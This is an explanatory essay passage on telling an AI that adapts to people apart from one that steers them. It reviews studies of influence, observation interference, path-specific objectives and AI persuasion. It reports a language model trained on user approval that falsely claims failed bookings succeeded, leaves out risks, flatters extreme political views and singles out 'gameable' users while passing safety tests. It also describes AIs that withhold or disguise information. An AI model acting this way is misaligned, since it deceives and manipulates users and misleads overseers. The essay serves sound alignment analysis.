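Belief-AI, the agent that Yu and colleagues trained with a simulated person who infers its goal, almost certainly influences people as Carroll and colleagues define influence, though Carroll and colleagues don't discuss this agent. A person who sees it set off toward the star forms a belief they wouldn't have formed if it had stood still, and beliefs are part of $\theta$.

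However, Carroll and colleagues also say that a change in belief alone should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function. A player who follows Belief-AI to the star has learned where their partner is going, but may like stars no more than before. So Belief-AI changes people's beliefs and actions, but the experiments don't show that it changes what they want.

### Language models trained on users' approval

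Training on user feedback creates an incentive similar to the one in the invented example of Bob. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training, and before the feedback training it behaved well in nearly all the test conversations.

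Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to get good ratings in harmful ways. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the risks. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme.

In a therapy setting, the researchers then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged their harmful plans. It gave everyone else sensible advice, so an average over all users would barely show the problem.

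Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety data into the training reduced the harm only a little, but it improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give false reassurance. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

When Williams and colleagues gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad, some of the reasoning looked like deliberate strategy, but more often the models justified whatever training had rewarded. The definition of steering therefore covers influence that training selects for, whether or not the AI represents a plan to change anyone.

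The users were simulated, the model is several generations old, and Williams and colleagues call one of the settings unrealistic. But they argue that imperfect feedback caused the result rather than their training method, so a stronger optimiser should exploit that feedback more effectively.

### When a helpful AI hides information

The models in that study pursued a bad objective, but Emmons and colleagues proved that even an AI with exactly the person's own reward sometimes does best by limiting what the person can see. They say an action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person more information.

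A shared reward often favours openness. In one example from Emmons and colleagues, the AI installs software for an experiment, and the installation works half the time. Running the experiment earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, running it would lose half a point on average, so the person should skip it and earn nothing. With a log, they can run it only after a successful installation and earn half a point on average. The best AI therefore switches the log on, even though the log will sometimes show that its installation failed. Emmons and colleagues also prove that if the AI sees nothing that the person doesn't, the two can always play optimally without interference.

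They identify three situations in which interference can pay.

A person chooses from a list of software versions. The AI has information about which ones are compatible with the rest of the system, but it can't tell the person and can only help by removing entries from the list. The best plan is to remove the incompatible ones. If the AI can send messages without penalty and the person understands them, it no longer needs to interfere.

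An AI can have an incentive to mislead a person when it needs to learn what they want. For example, someone is choosing between two computers of the same type, and the AI will later choose for them. It can learn which type they prefer by disguising one computer as the other type and watching what they pick. This incentive disappears if the person and the AI can send each other messages, or if the person plays optimally and uses the choice to signal their preference.

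**The person makes mistakes.** One of two commands is worthless and the other is worth 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A short summary shows which is better, and the full manual also shows by how much. Suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$. After reading the summary, they value the better command at 4 points and choose it 98% of the time, earning 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, they choose it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 point and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, earning 3.86 on average. The AI therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual. A message channel would not obviously help, because the AI has no private information to pass on.

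The third situation can become extreme. In a simulated shopping game with five products, the AI's best plan was to hide four of them when the person chose almost at random. The AI was then in effect choosing for the person, sometimes with less information than they had.

Interference can also be less harmful than it looks. If the person knows that the AI removes only incompatible versions, the short list tells them more than the full one would. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the person knows the AI's whole policy, some optimal solution always avoids interference. But that solution may require the person to follow an unnatural code. The researchers also expect interference to remain a practical problem where people and AI can talk, because messages take time and people can misunderstand them. They suggest that future systems could show users when they are interfering and let users override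 the interference.

### Five places to draw the line

Neither a shared reward nor good intentions rules out steering, so a designer who wants to prevent it needs a separate test. Four examples show how the candidate tests differ. In the fire example, the AI heads for the hydrant, counting on the person to switch. In the card-sorting task, the teacher overestimates the learner, so the learner says it is still unsure of the rule. A robot arm takes a detour to show which bottle it is reaching for. In the Overcooked study by Hong and colleagues, the agent stands in front of the onions until its partner goes for tomatoes.

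| Test | Hydrant | Corrected belief | Detour | Blocked onions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No departure from what would happen if the AI did nothing | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Beliefs move only toward the truth | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The person's own goal is served | Usually passes | Passes | Passes if it helps more than it costs | Depends on the person |
| The person knows and can refuse | Passes if the AI explains | Passes | Passes if the AI explains | Fails |
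| No incentive that runs through the person's mind | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails, though blocking may still pay |

#### Inaction as the baseline

The first test prohibits all four actions because each changes what the person believes or does. The constrained objective in the earlier table uses this rule, and in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, its only optimal policy was to do nothing.

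It also depends on what counts as inaction, which isn't obvious for a system built to show people content. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks by upvotes would probably show it. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

A narrower test would count only changes in preferences as steering. The hydrant, the corrected belief and the detour would then pass. The blocked onions would pass only if the partner was avoiding an obstacle and hadn't come to prefer tomatoes, and the scores can't show whether that was so.

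#### True beliefs

The second test allows all four. Blocking the onions passes because the agent changes what the partner does by physically getting in the way, and the partner's belief that it is in the way is true.

The hydrant case has a different weakness. The person correctly believes that the AI is going for the hydrant, but the AI made this true by going there. If it had gone for the extinguisher, the opposite belief would have been true. An AI that is allowed to create only true beliefs about its own plans can still choose the plan that gets the reaction it needs.

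True statements can also mislead by omission, as when the model in the user-feedback study left out the risks of a harmful choice. A stricter rule would require the AI to reveal everything relevant, but the manual example shows that more information can lead to worse decisions.

#### The person's own goal

The third test comes closest to what people usually mean by help. The teacher wants the learner to learn, so correcting the false belief serves that goal. The person at the fire wants it out quickly, but they may also want to avoid carrying a heavy extinguisher. If they would walk five extra steps to avoid carrying it, a successful swap is equivalent to 11 steps for them, and the AI should take the 10-step walk. The test works only if the AI's score includes these preferences.

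Blocking the onions is harder to classify as adapting or steering. The agent was pursuing a bonus for tomato soup, so blocking helps a partner who wants points but frustrates one who wanted to make onion soup.

If preferences can change, the test also has to specify when the person's goal counts. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Overcooked in which people come to enjoy whatever they do. A weight $\theta$ from 0 to 1 measures how much the person enjoys delivering onions to the pot rather than finished soups to the counter. Each onion delivered moves $\theta$ half the remaining distance to 1, so someone who starts at 0 reaches 0.5 after one onion and 0.875 after three. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so a person who fully prefers onions gets up to 2 points more enjoyment per soup.

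An AI that maximises real-time reward then has a reason to block the plates until the person starts delivering onions and learns to like it. An AI that maximises initial reward has a reason to keep the person away from the onions, in case they come to like delivering them. Both AIs serve the person's own goals, but the first uses the goals the person has at each moment and the second uses the goals they started with.

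#### Disclosure and consent

Disclosure would work well in the fire example. The AI could say that it is taking the hydrant and ask the person to fetch the extinguisher. If the person refused, the AI would lose a few steps by turning back. A robot arm could likewise explain that it exaggerates its movements to make them clearer, and the exaggeration would still work. But telling someone that the AI is blocking the onions doesn't help them reach the onions. So the test has to require both disclosure and a real chance to refuse.

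The hydrant plan isn't manipulation under the earlier definition, which requires covert steering toward a hidden objective. Blocking the onions could be, depending on what the partner knew about the tomato bonus.

Research on political persuasion gives some reason to doubt that influence shrinks once people know about it. Language models are already effective at such persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

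Labelling a message as AI-written seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy moved views by almost 10 points. Labelling the messages as written by AI or by a human expert didn't change this, although most participants believed the labels. Knowing that a message comes from an AI may even make people less guarded. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people were more open to opposing views when they thought an AI was the source.

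Disclosure therefore doesn't reliably keep influence small. It is useful because people who know what an AI is trying to do can argue with it, check its claims or end the conversation. An "AI-generated" label alone does little to help them do any of these, because it doesn't reveal the AI's aim.

#### No incentive through the person's mind

The fifth test examines how the AI chooses its actions, using a *causal influence diagram*. Arrows in the diagram run from the AI's action to the parts of the world it affects, and from there to the reward. If a path runs from the action through the person's beliefs to the reward, the AI can gain by changing those beliefs. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which gives a formal account of intention, shows that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the same kind of path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward.

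Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose cutting such paths during training. The designer first marks some parts of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for them and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. Political beliefs are one example. The training program then scores each action $a$ as if the delicate part $Z$ had developed as it would under a default action $\bar a$:

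$$U\big(a,\, Z_{\bar a}\big) \quad \text{instead of} \quad U\big(a,\, Z_a\big).$$

This is close to keeping only the first part of the sum at the start of the section. The AI can still respond to changes it didn't plan. In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long path, because it scores the short one as if the person were still standing there. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

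Applying the method to people's beliefs sacrifices a lot of performance. In the fire example, the AI scores the hydrant plan at 12 steps and takes the long walk, even if the person would gladly have switched. The card-sorting learner assigns no value to correcting the teacher, because the correction helps only by changing the teacher's mind. In the earlier example with two goals, the AI scores the detour at 4 points and the direct step at 5, so it takes the direct step, although the detour would actually have earned 7.2.

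If the designer treats only the partner's mind as delicate, the agent no longer gains by changing the partner's plan. But it might still gain by physically keeping onions out of a pot that it is trying to fill with tomatoes, as in the blocked-onion example. To prevent that, the designer would have to treat the partner's freedom of movement as delicate too.

Removing an AI's incentive to change users' preferences doesn't stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender system where users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method only slowed the drift in users' preferences, though it didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, and even random recommendations caused some drift. It makes an AI safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm, and Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is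 hard to prove. The method must also predict what would have happened under the default action, which over several steps requires assumptions that experiments alone can't confirm.

### How far the two can be separated

The best argument that adapting and steering can be separated is that designers can already build AI partners that do much more of one than the other. Behavior-AI trained with a simulated person who ignored its intentions, but it still adapted to real people and scored higher with them than the self-play agent did.

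Giving up steering reduces joint performance, and the loss can be estimated. At the fire, if the probability $q$ that the person switches is above one third, the long walk takes on average $6q - 2$ more steps than the hydrant plan. That is 0.4 steps if the person switches 40% of the time and 4 steps if they always switch. In Yu and colleagues' simulations with an attentive partner, Behavior-AI scored about 0.11 less than Belief-AI.

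Designers can also let an AI benefit from some effects on a person's mind but not others. In their recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system gain by earning their loyalty with good recommendations. The designer of a kitchen partner could similarly let the AI benefit from people's reactions to true information about its plans and knowledge, but not from changing what they like or restricting where they can go. This would allow the hydrant plan, the learner's comment and the detour, but not blocking the onions.

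The best argument against separability is that this rule depends on the designer's judgment about which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use a second example to show that this judgment can't be derived mathematically. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes now but will be glad of once she has more energy. Her ratings are numerically identical to Bob's, and the AI affects her mood in the same way it affects his beliefs. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any objective that uses only the numbers has to treat them alike.

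Beliefs and preferences are also hard to separate in practice. Methods that infer what people want from their behaviour also pick up their moods, biases and false beliefs. An influence that seems harmless once may also become harmful when repeated. A player who follows Belief-AI to the star in one game has responded to useful information, but after hundreds of games the same player might have stopped forming their own plans, even if the AI never had an incentive to cause this.

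Another objection is that good partners steer each other all the time. In the office-supply game, the person made one paperclip and one staple because of how the robot would react. A rule against counting on a partner's reaction would prohibit much of what makes teams work, so the problem can't be steering itself.

Both arguments are partly right. Engineers can separate adaptation from steering once someone has specified which parts of a person the AI must not use to raise its score, and they can estimate how much the restriction lowers that score. But they can't work out what those parts are from the shared reward or the causal diagram. The choice is easy in a short game with stars and triangles, because it matters very little to the person which shape they go to. It is much harder for an assistant that spends months helping someone decide what to eat, study or believe. In that case the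 person should have a say in which kinds of influence they accept, and a way to change their mind later without persuading the AI first.
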